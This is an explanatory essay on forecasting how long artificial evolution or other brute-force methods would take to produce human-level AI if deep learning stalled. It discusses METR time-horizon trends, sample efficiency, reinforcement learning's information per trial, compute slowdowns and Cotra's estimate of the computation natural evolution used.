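# How long until artificial evolution or other brute-force methods could produce human-level AI if deep learning stalls

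## What does the question ask?

Suppose deep learning, the method behind today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, stops improving while those systems still fall short of people. The question is how many years it would then take to reach human-level AI by brute force, which is one candidate for replacing deep learning. Brute-force methods use very large amounts of computation in place of an understanding of intelligence. In artificial evolution, the main example, researchers would run an abbreviated form of evolution on computers to find what they had failed to design. Forecasts of human-level AI usually assume instead that deep learning will keep improving as it has recently.

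This is a conditional forecast of how long these methods would take if deep learning stalled, whatever the chance of a stall. Someone can think a stall very unlikely and still believe that, if one came, evolution would need eighty years. "How long until human-level AI?" is a different question, because its answer averages over every course the technology might take. "How likely is a stall?" is also a separate question, and the arguments about it are largely about how many examples a network needs in order to learn. For the conditional forecast, time is counted from the date of the stall, starting with whatever computers and AI models exist by then.

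A forecast of when evolution "could" produce human-level AI can also reasonably assume that nothing like a nuclear war or a ban on the research intervenes. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this allowance in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), where he qualifies his predictions about AI with the phrase "absent defeaters". His defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He grants that a lack of resources might or might not count as one. But getting enough resources is most of the problem for a brute-force method, so a search that nobody would have the resources to run should not count as one that could succeed.

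### The terms

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, but a system that could do the work of an accountant, a novelist and a physicist at least as well as people do would be much closer. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that any such system will perform at exactly the human level in every field, since software is already superhuman in many.

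The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey's median was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

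Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce error, computing each change from a sample of the data. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w is 2 and the input is 3, the network outputs 6. If the correct output is 9, the squared error is (3w − 9)², and its slope at w = 2 is −18, so the error falls as w rises. SGD therefore raises w a little. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18 and the output becomes 6.54. SGD then repeats the process with another example. In a large model, each step adjusts billions of weights at once.

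An evolutionary algorithm can work on the same problem without using a slope. It varies candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. For the toy network, it might start with a hundred random values of w, keep the ten whose outputs are closest to 9, make ten slightly altered copies of each, and repeat. The test that scores the candidates is called the fitness function. Here it measures closeness to 9; for a simulated walking robot, it might measure the distance covered in a minute. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evaluating the fitness function is typically the part of the process that takes the most computation. To score a candidate for intelligence, the computer may have to simulate something like a brain as it develops, and then as it learns and thinks.

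Evolution can also set the weights of a neural network, so an evolutionary search might produce a system much like one produced by deep learning. Here, "deep learning stalls" means that progress from training by SGD stalls, so an evolved neural network that reached human level would count as a success for evolution.

Computation is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, which Shulman and Bostrom, like many writers, call "FLOPS". Their example of a fast machine was the Japanese K computer, the most powerful in the world when they wrote. It ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, or nearly 10^21 FLOP in a day.

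An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. According to Shulman and Bostrom, simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1,200,000 FLOP/s with an electrically realistic one, a difference of about three orders of magnitude. Estimates of the computation behind natural evolution are far larger. A well-known one, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is about 10^41 FLOP.

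### The argument from evolution

The case for expecting artificial evolution to work begins with the fact that natural evolution did. Chalmers puts it in three lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The second line rests on evolution's lack of foresight. Evolution produced human brains by blind variation and selection, so people, who can plan, should in principle be able to reach the same level of intelligence much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

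Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument, including that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He answers by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, and anyone who believes evolution needed enormous luck must now deny the first. The change clarifies the argument but doesn't remove the worry about luck.

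The argument also leaves the date almost entirely open, because Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. It can show that human-level AI is feasible, but not whether reaching it would take thirty years or three hundred.

Moravec's comparison has a similar gap. Birds proved that flight was possible, but aeroplanes did not flap their wings, and an engineer could not have learned from birds alone whether imitating them was the quick way to fly or the slow one. Shulman and Bostrom split the evolutionary argument into two versions at this step. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and assume that this was "non-hard", meaning roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would end up with intelligence like ours. The versions differ in how they get from there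 to machine intelligence.

In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is evidence about how hard it is to produce human-level intelligence. If a blind process managed it without extraordinary luck, then it should not be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they choose, and they will probably succeed before long. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this inference from evolution to engineers requires some optimism about human cleverness, and that the evidence for such optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone with enough faith in AI researchers doesn't need the argument, since researchers that clever could solve problems that were too hard for evolution.

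The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on a premise about hardware rather than on cleverness in general. It assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the relevant part of natural evolution's selection. If so, and if intelligence was not hard to evolve, engineers could get results like evolution's by running a similar process. One can estimate how much computation evolution involved, subtract what an engineer could skip, and ask when anyone could afford the rest.

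A stall in deep learning would weaken the two versions unequally. It would count directly against the argument from problem difficulty, because the best-funded engineers in the field would have tried their best method and got stuck. The premise about hardware would survive, at least in principle, since a computer performs the same number of operations per second whether or not SGD has stalled. This is why it is natural to ask about brute force after a stall. Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need great luck, and a stall might weaken that assumption somewhat by suggesting that workable designs for intelligence are rarer than people had hoped.

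### Where AI stands in December 2026

Nothing in the current record looks like a stall. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled engineer five hours, its time horizon is five hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

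From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to a January update from METR (2026). Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

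The pace has surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that less than two months later a new model was estimated at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. She did not take the number literally, because METR's task set contained few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

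The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Treating each doubling as an equal step is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

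AI is still some way from human level on messier work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June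 to October than the extrapolations predict.

If Naam is right, AI is less capable at real work than the famous chart suggests and is improving more slowly, but it is still improving. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a separate METR study of the AI company Anthropic suggests that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with no observed bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

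### A stall is not a slowdown

In a slowdown, deep learning keeps progressing at a lower rate, for example because computing power grows more slowly. In a stall, more data and computation no longer bring it nearer to human level, and the halt lasts. As a rough projection, going from a time horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes a little over six doublings, or just under two years at 3.6 months each. If each doubling took two years instead, which would be a severe slowdown, deep learning would still get there in more than twelve years, whereas after a stall only a different method could.

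It could be hard to tell a stall in deep learning from a slowdown caused by a lack of computation while it is happening. If companies stopped building data centres and progress then flattened, nobody would know whether more computation would have helped. A flat line on a benchmark that models have nearly maxed out is not evidence of a stall either. Convincing evidence would be several years in which computation and data grew but models improved little across many kinds of work. No one has observed this, and the premise of the question runs against the trend.

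The question matters even if a stall is unlikely, because a stall can account for most of the chance that human-level AI arrives late. Suppose a forecaster gives a stall a 10% chance. She thinks human-level AI will arrive by 2045 with 95% probability if there is no stall, and with 20% probability if there is one. Her overall probability for 2045 is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. The stall accounts for 8 of the remaining 12.5 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, so her forecasts for 2060 or 2100 should depend heavily on how fast the fallback methods are.

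There is also a practical reason to make the question conditional. Sarma and colleagues recommend building AI forecasts around conditional questions because decision-makers learn little about what to do from a probability alone. They compare this to defence planning, where governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely.

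## Could poor sample efficiency make deep learning stall?

Deep learning systems have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they improve little with each example or trial. They need many more examples than people do to learn most things. If useful examples ran out before the systems reached human level, deep learning could stall no matter how much computing power was available. Limits on computing power could also hold it back, but would more likely just slow it down.

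### How little one example changes a network

Each step of SGD follows this formula:

w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here w stands for the weights, B is the number of examples in the batch, and g₁ to g_B are the slopes of the error on each example. The step size η (eta) is a small positive number. In the toy network with one weight, a single example raised w by 0.18, but in a batch of 1,000 it would contribute only 0.00018.

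A larger step size doesn't solve the problem, because the slope describes the error only near the current weights and a long step can overshoot. With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the toy weight would jump from 2 to 5.6, and the squared error would rise from 9 to about 61. Different examples can also require different values of the same weight. Suppose a second example pairs the input 1 with the output 2. A weight of exactly 2 fits it perfectly, so any step that reduces the error on the first example increases it on the second. SGD handles such conflicts by changing the weights a little for each example, so that their values come to reflect an average over many examples. In a large language model, almost every weight takes part in many unrelated predictions. A fact that occurs once in the training text therefore tends to have only a slight lasting effect, whereas a person can remember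 a new colleague's name after hearing it once.

### What a child hears and what a model trains on

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour gets through roughly 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as much. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives similar numbers, perhaps a hundred million words heard by the age of 12 against tens of trillions of tokens for models, but argues that the gap is less damning than it looks.

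Word counts leave out everything a child sees and touches. Patel estimates the total with sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to a factor of between a hundred and several thousand. But he doubts the extra data explains much. Blind people miss most of it and are just as intelligent, and deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

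Networks can learn a good deal from about as much language as a child encounters. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues organise, has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. The first round drew more than 30 entries. On the contest's tests of grammar and comprehension, the winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants ordered the text from easy to hard to imitate childhood, but this mostly didn't help. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries that used more computation on the same limited text tended to score better.

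Researchers have since done similar work with speech. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, reported for the Russian science magazine N + 1 on a network trained on recordings of a thousand days of infants' surroundings. Its vocabulary grew at a similar pace to real children's. These results suggest that grammar and first words don't require trillions of tokens. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of what an adult knows, since no BabyLM entry could write software or draft a contract. Overall, infants still learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*.

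The gap appears outside language too. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel calculates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. A person can become competitive at the video game StarCraft II in well under a year. AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level at the game, imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played another 13,300 years' worth against itself.

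### Information per trial in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. RL now takes up most of the computation in training, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. RL also produces much less information per trial than pretraining does.

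A pass-or-fail result can carry at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per trial is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the model solves a type of problem 1% of the time. A success then carries log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and a failure carries about 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per trial, so a hundred trials give about 8 bits. In another Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel compares this with supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answer every time and can learn up to −log₂ p bits from each one, where p is the probability it gave that answer beforehand.

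| Chance of success | Pass-or-fail result (bits) | Correct answer shown (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row is roughly the success rate of an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Patel adds that, if the usual scaling laws hold, each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. Learning from scratch would then use most of its computation at the success rates in the lower rows, where RL learns almost nothing per attempt.

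The attempts are also long. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reasoning models of the time wrote over 10,000 tokens for each pass-or-fail result. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens. Pretraining supplies perhaps 3 bits of information per token. Ord notes that such bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that graders can award partial credit. He also grants that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board. He guesses that RL deepens the skills that companies choose to train but loses the breadth that came automatically with pretraining.

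RL works very well even though it provides far fewer bits of information than pretraining. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps. It argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the information pretraining provides about which word comes next is irrelevant to whether a program runs. One piece of evidence is that companies can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, which provides far more bits but does worse than RL in practice.

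According to the same post, RL works only on a model that is already strong. It can make small, precise changes to what a model does, but it could never teach language from scratch. Companies therefore add "mid-training" on examples that resemble the target tasks, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to work. If deep learning stalls, one likely place is on tasks such as running a two-year research programme, where success is too rare for RL and nobody has the examples for mid-training.

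A related worry is that reinforcement learning (RL) may become too expensive to scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's published results that a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation gives the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer. He concludes that such increases in RL will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on RL scaling is limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

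### What theory says about learning from averages

SGD learns from averages over examples, and an average can lose information that the individual examples contain. The computer scientist Michael Kearns made this precise in 1993 with a model called statistical-query learning. A statistical-query algorithm specifies a tolerance τ (tau) and a function whose value on any example lies between −1 and 1. It gets back the function's average over all examples, accurate only to within τ, and never sees the individual examples. Gradient descent with noisy gradients fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples.

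Kearns showed that no such algorithm can efficiently learn parity. In this problem, a secret set of positions determines the label of each n-bit string. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first and third, 1001 has the label 1 and 1011 has the label 0.

Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a random one. On random strings, the labels for any two different sets of positions agree exactly half the time, even if the sets differ by a single position, so an algorithm can't find the right set by gradually improving its guess. With strings of n bits and a tolerance of τ, any one query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² sets out of the 2ⁿ possible, and for all the others it may return the same uninformative answer. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of 2ⁿ × τ² queries,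 which is about 10²⁴ for 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001.

Averaging the examples destroys information that they contain individually. An algorithm that can use them one at a time can solve the problem easily, because each example gives an equation about which positions are secret. A computer can solve slightly more than a hundred of these equations by school algebra in a fraction of a second.

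We can infer little about real tasks from this theorem. It covers noisy averages, and Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon have proved that SGD on single examples with precise arithmetic can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm, although the networks in their proof are too contrived to use. Real tasks also tend to reward partial progress, so a half-right translation has a lower error than a random one. Even parity becomes easy if the training data shows the running total after each bit, because the network then has to learn only whether each bit counts. Worked solutions make mathematics easier to learn in the same way, by showing the intermediate steps.

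People can't spot a 100-bit parity by looking at examples either, unless they know the algebra, so the result doesn't reveal an ability that people have and SGD lacks. It also doesn't favour artificial evolution, which selects by average score as well and would fail too.

### Arguments for and against a ceiling

Several prominent researchers believe that current methods will fall short. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He expected the current approach to make some further progress and then peter out. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on RL, is known for the "bitter lesson", his observation that methods relying on computation eventually beat methods relying on human knowledge. On the same podcast two months earlier, he said that language models use massive computation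 but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Rogers, 2026). If he is right, language models depend on knowledge that people have to provide.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, said in 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. 80,000 Hours reports that within a few months GPT-3.5 could say what happens to the object with some consistency. By 2025 LeCun said that human-level AI might be several years away rather than decades.

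The more careful version of the argument is about work whose details aren't in any training set. A new employee spends months learning how one company operates, what the boss really wants and which shortcuts cause trouble. Current models can't accumulate experience this way, an ability called continual learning, because they don't update their weights as they work. In a thread reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel disputes the common claim that today's systems would transform the economy even if all progress stopped. 80,000 Hours lists continual learning among the breakthroughs AI might need to do most jobs, but says some combination of more pretraining and longer inputs might be enough instead.

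One answer is that companies can buy or generate the data. They already spend billions of dollars a year on people who write sample solutions and grading rubrics for tasks ranging from formatting documents to drafting securities filings. Although Patel emphasizes the gap, he thinks this may be good business. Training a human programmer on every public code repository would be absurd, because that person could then work on only one project at a time, whereas a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Models can also produce data themselves. For mathematics, 80,000 Hours describes having a model attempt 100,000 problems, keeping the solutions that are verified as correct, and training the next model on them.

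Better data has driven most of the recent gains in pretraining efficiency, at least at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of yearly public training recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, so the split at the frontier might be different. If it is similar, algorithms have improved slowly and the field has made up for it with data. That can continue in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to see how it could in business strategy, where a result may take years and arrive only once.

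Models also learn from their context, the text they are currently processing. Given three examples of an invented rule, a good model will often apply it correctly to a fourth case without any change to its weights. This in-context learning can be about as fast as human learning. The slow averaging of SGD doesn't limit it, because SGD has already produced the ability to learn this way. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends unless it has written notes for the next one, and those notes would have to be very good to replace what a person learns in a year on the job.

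Another answer is that the comparison with people is unfair, because a baby starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random numbers. This is the main argument of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A learner with good expectations about how the world works needs only a few examples to learn something new. One commenter on the essay cites an experiment in which researchers built general human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into an RL system. The system then learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people.

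Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with 1 to 2% coding for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. He also points out that a trained programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs a comparable effort. In the comments on the essay, the neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argues that nobody can train a general learning algorithm for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, give it 30 hours in a car, and get a competent driver. If anyone could, he says, they would have done it, since it would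 be far easier than what Waymo did.

The essay replies that someone perhaps could, with a model much larger than one that fits in a car. It gives a 60% chance that a greatly scaled-up version of an existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. So the two sides disagree more about whether closing the gap requires anything exotic than about the gap itself.

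Sheer size probably won't close it. The best-known scaling law, from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, gives the error of a language model with N weights and D tokens of training data as

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, A and B are constants, and E is the part of the error that no model can remove. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between weights and data, the weights term is about 0.82 times the data term. If the network then became infinitely large, the weights term would vanish, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or between eight and nine. Patel rounds this to ten and notes that people are thousands to millions of times as sample-efficient as the models, so people must be on a different curve.

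The formula describes one way of training, and performance might improve with data at a different rate under other methods. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets, and speculates that human brains do something similar. There is some evidence that networks can learn more from small datasets than people had assumed. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which each puzzle has its own rule, and scored 7% on the harder second version. The result shows that the usual figures overstate how much data SGD needs, although puzzles on small coloured grids are very different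 from office work.

Poor sample efficiency seems more likely to make deep learning expensive and uneven than to stop it. A stall would require large areas of valuable work where nobody can buy or generate enough data, learning in context isn't enough, and nobody finds a better training method. Each of these is possible, and data is most likely to fall short for messy, long-term work. But AI is improving at that work too, from a lower base.

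### How forecasts of slow progress have fared

People who predict ceilings for deep learning have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. When one of them said "six months", six to eighteen months was a good estimate.

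Todd's forecasts were among the more bullish, yet in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes this to averaging an older, slower trend with a faster one that proved accurate, and to not appreciating that on this type of curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

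Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

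Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and RL gets the most feedback, so they don't settle whether the same methods will succeed in business strategy. The test also covered only eighteen months, when computing power was still growing quickly, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that deep learning will stall in 2031.

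### When computing power stops growing so fast

Todd argues in his 80,000 Hours article that progress will probably slow around 2030 unless AI itself prevents the slowdown. AI's total computing power has been tripling every year. Until recently, chipmakers could keep up by switching production lines from mobile phone chips to AI chips, but AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. If ASML could support only 20% annual growth in the number of chips, and each chip improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

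Electricity and people could run short at around the same time. The article projects that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold expansion would take 40% or more. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of researchers can't keep multiplying indefinitely either. If growth in computing and research staff both slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. Todd places the decisive period between 2028 and 2032. He gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving before the slowdown and a 30% chance of arriving somewhat later, but before 2036. He warns that these estimates can move by 25 points depending on the day.

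Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned a similar idea into a formal model of METR's time horizons. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computation, and each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Putting these together gives

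growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and λ/β measures how strongly extra experiments speed up the algorithms. The paper infers that γ is constant because horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ is constant, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon.

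Their estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the overall multiplier about 0.9. If computing grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did in those years. If computing only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly fourteen months to double. At the 50% annual growth in the ASML scenario, doubling the horizon would take about two years.

Whitfill and colleagues based their dates on OpenAI's projections of its own computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend would imply. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

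The model's main assumption is that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do AI research so well that progress accelerates without more chips. The model also assumes that γ is constant. This was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which the training method stays the same and only the amount of computation varies. A straight line fitted well, but the gains levelled off slightly at the top. If that levelling is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays. A one-week horizon, for example, would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

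Progress is already ahead of the forecast dates. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach one working month, or about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, before any slowdown in chips. The model could explain such fast doubling only if computing power grew about fourteenfold a year, but 80,000 Hours puts recent growth at three- to fivefold. Something else must have contributed, most likely large-scale RL and perhaps AI's help with research. The central claim could still hold once those gains run out, since they don't make computing power irrelevant.

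Whether brute force is a useful fallback depends heavily on why deep learning stalls. If poor sample efficiency were the cause, there would be less reason to use today's enormous data centres for training ever-larger networks, and some of that capacity could go to artificial evolution. A shortage of chips or electricity would limit artificial evolution sooner than deep learning, because evolution is likely to need far more computation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Cotra's estimate for natural evolution is about five million billion times that.

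## How much computation did natural evolution use?

Nobody can measure evolution's computation directly, since a worm's nervous system doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does. A rough total is still useful because that much computation was enough to produce human intelligence at least once. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) found no case in which researchers had evolved, from scratch and without human help, a program that would take an average programmer even an hour to write. He concluded that the task needed more computing power than researchers had, and an estimate of evolution's total suggests how much more.

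Forecasters have estimated evolution's computation in two ways. Some take the computation done by all the animals alive at one time and multiply it by the length of evolutionary history. Others start with the sunlight that reaches Earth and work out how much computation it could have powered.

### Cotra's count of nervous systems

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's, which is close to human-level AI but not identical. Cotra calls her figure the evolution anchor and calculates it as follows:

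total = time since the first neurons × animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal

Virtually all animals have neurons, so she assumes that neurons appeared when animals split from other organisms, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶. For the other two numbers she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time, and she takes 10²¹. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and Cotra assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. The result is

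10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Leaving out animals with large brains makes little difference because there are so many worms. Cotra puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a hundred billion times as much as a nematode, but there are more than a hundred billion nematodes for each person. Today's seven or eight billion people therefore perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵. For most of history the difference was much greater. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, who together performed at most 10²² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same throughout.

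The same method gives about 10²⁴ FLOP for one human brain from birth to age 32. Evolution's total is 10¹⁷ times as large.

Cotra describes the worms as standing in for our average ancestor, but most of the animals in her count were not our ancestors. As Anson Ho points out in a summary for Epoch AI, the anchor includes neural computation across many branches of the evolutionary tree. Some of this belongs in the total, because selection requires some animals to be outcompeted. But the nematodes' branch split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and since then nematodes have affected the evolution of human brains only as part of the environment. A count of our own line would probably be lower. If our line had averaged ten billion animals at a time, each with a brain like a mouse's, which Cotra puts at about 10¹² FLOP/s, the total would be 10³⁸ FLOP, a thousandth of her figure. The ten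 billion is only an illustration, and our earliest ancestors with neurons were tiny and probably very numerous.

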